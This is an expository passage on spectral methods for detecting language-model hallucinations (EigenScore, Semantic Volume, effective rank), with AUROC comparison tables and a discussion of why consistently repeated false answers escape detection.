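Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on models from 2022 and 2023. The table gives results for LLaMA-7B on four sets of questions. Results are measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores would give 50%. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were under the probabilities it assigned, and lexical similarity measures how many words the sampled answers share.

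| Questions | Perplexity | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 64.1% | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| SQuAD | 57.5% | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Natural Questions | 74.0% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| TriviaQA | 83.6% | 82.6% | 82.7% |

EigenScore helped most on CoQA and SQuAD, which have longer answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, perplexity did slightly better and needs no repeated sampling. Hidden states from the middle layers worked better than those from the first or last layers, which fits the results of Skean and colleagues. Accuracy dropped when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, rose above 1.

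In *Semantic Volume*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to models whose hidden states are not available. Their method samples 20 answers, converts each into a vector with a separate text-embedding model, scales the vectors to length 1 and projects them onto 20 principal directions. The score is the log-determinant of ZᵀZ + 10⁻¹⁰I. On 5,000 TriviaQA answers from Llama 3.2 1B, half of them false, the score's AUROC was 79.7%, compared with 73.9% for semantic entropy and 73.3% for lexical similarity. The comparison did not include EigenScore.

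Li and colleagues describe semantic entropy as a special case of their score, Semantic Volume, but the idealised answers do not support this. With ten answers and no projection, going from one group to an even split raises Semantic Volume by 23.9, but going from a nine-to-one split to an even split raises it by only 1.0. The constant 10⁻¹⁰ is an extremely strict tolerance, so near-duplicate answers can have a large effect on the score.

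The score was also used to find ambiguous questions, such as "Who played Spiderman?", by measuring the spread of paraphrases of the question. This worked much less well. On a test set with equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, accuracy was 58.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of ambiguous questions that were flagged with the share of flagged questions that were ambiguous, was 69.1%, compared with 66.7% for calling every question ambiguous.

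*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log-determinant with an effective rank computed from the singular values of the matrix of answer vectors. This removes α. The table gives the mean AUROC over four sets of questions.

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.4% | 76.2% | 75.9% |
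| Llama 2 13B | 75.5% | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7% | 77.1% | 77.4% |

Effective rank came first on eight of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but the averages differ by less than a percentage point. The choice of formula seems to matter little here, perhaps because all three scores rise when the answers disagree. The spectral scores have a practical advantage over semantic entropy, which needs another language model to decide which answers mean the same thing.

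Researchers also use the log-determinant with models that answer questions about images. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes versions that use the answer vectors' covariance, inner products or cosine similarities. The last two are the same for vectors of length 1.

### Answers that are consistently wrong

If a model gives the same false answer ten times, the vectors agree as closely as they would for ten copies of the correct answer. EigenScore depends only on the inner products between the vectors, so if the vectors in both sets have the same lengths, the two sets get the same score and no threshold can separate them. The opposite error is also possible. A model asked to name a European river could give ten different correct answers and receive a high score.

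Li and colleagues say their method does not cover confident errors, and Wang and colleagues note that a model can be confidently wrong when what it has learned is outdated. Chen and colleagues tried to catch some of these errors by clipping activations in the next-to-last layer at the highest and lowest 0.2% of each neuron's recent values, which should make the model less confident and its answers more varied. Clipping raised the AUROC of EigenScore for LLaMA-7B on CoQA from 79.3% to 80.4%. They did not report results for repeated false answers separately, so the gain may come from other errors.

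In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and reported separate results for different kinds of error. They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and sampling settings. If the model answered correctly under any of these conditions, they called its original error a semantic illusion. If it never answered correctly and never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation. If it never answered correctly but sometimes admitted uncertainty, they put the question in a third category, which they did not count as hallucination.

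The detection methods gave their highest scores to answers in this third category, where the model had already expressed doubt. They performed worst on confabulations, for which the model's internal signals were more informative than its words. High average detection rates can therefore hide poor results on the errors readers are least likely to notice.

When a model invents a different date in each sample, its answers spread out and EigenScore can detect the confabulation. It misses confabulations when the false answers agree. For semantic illusions, sampling across paraphrases instead of repeating one wording should help, because at least one paraphrase produces a different answer. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases were enough for their labels to become stable. When every wording leads to the same false answer, a detector can't rely on spread and has to use other evidence,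 such as a reference text or what the hidden states encode about the particular answer.
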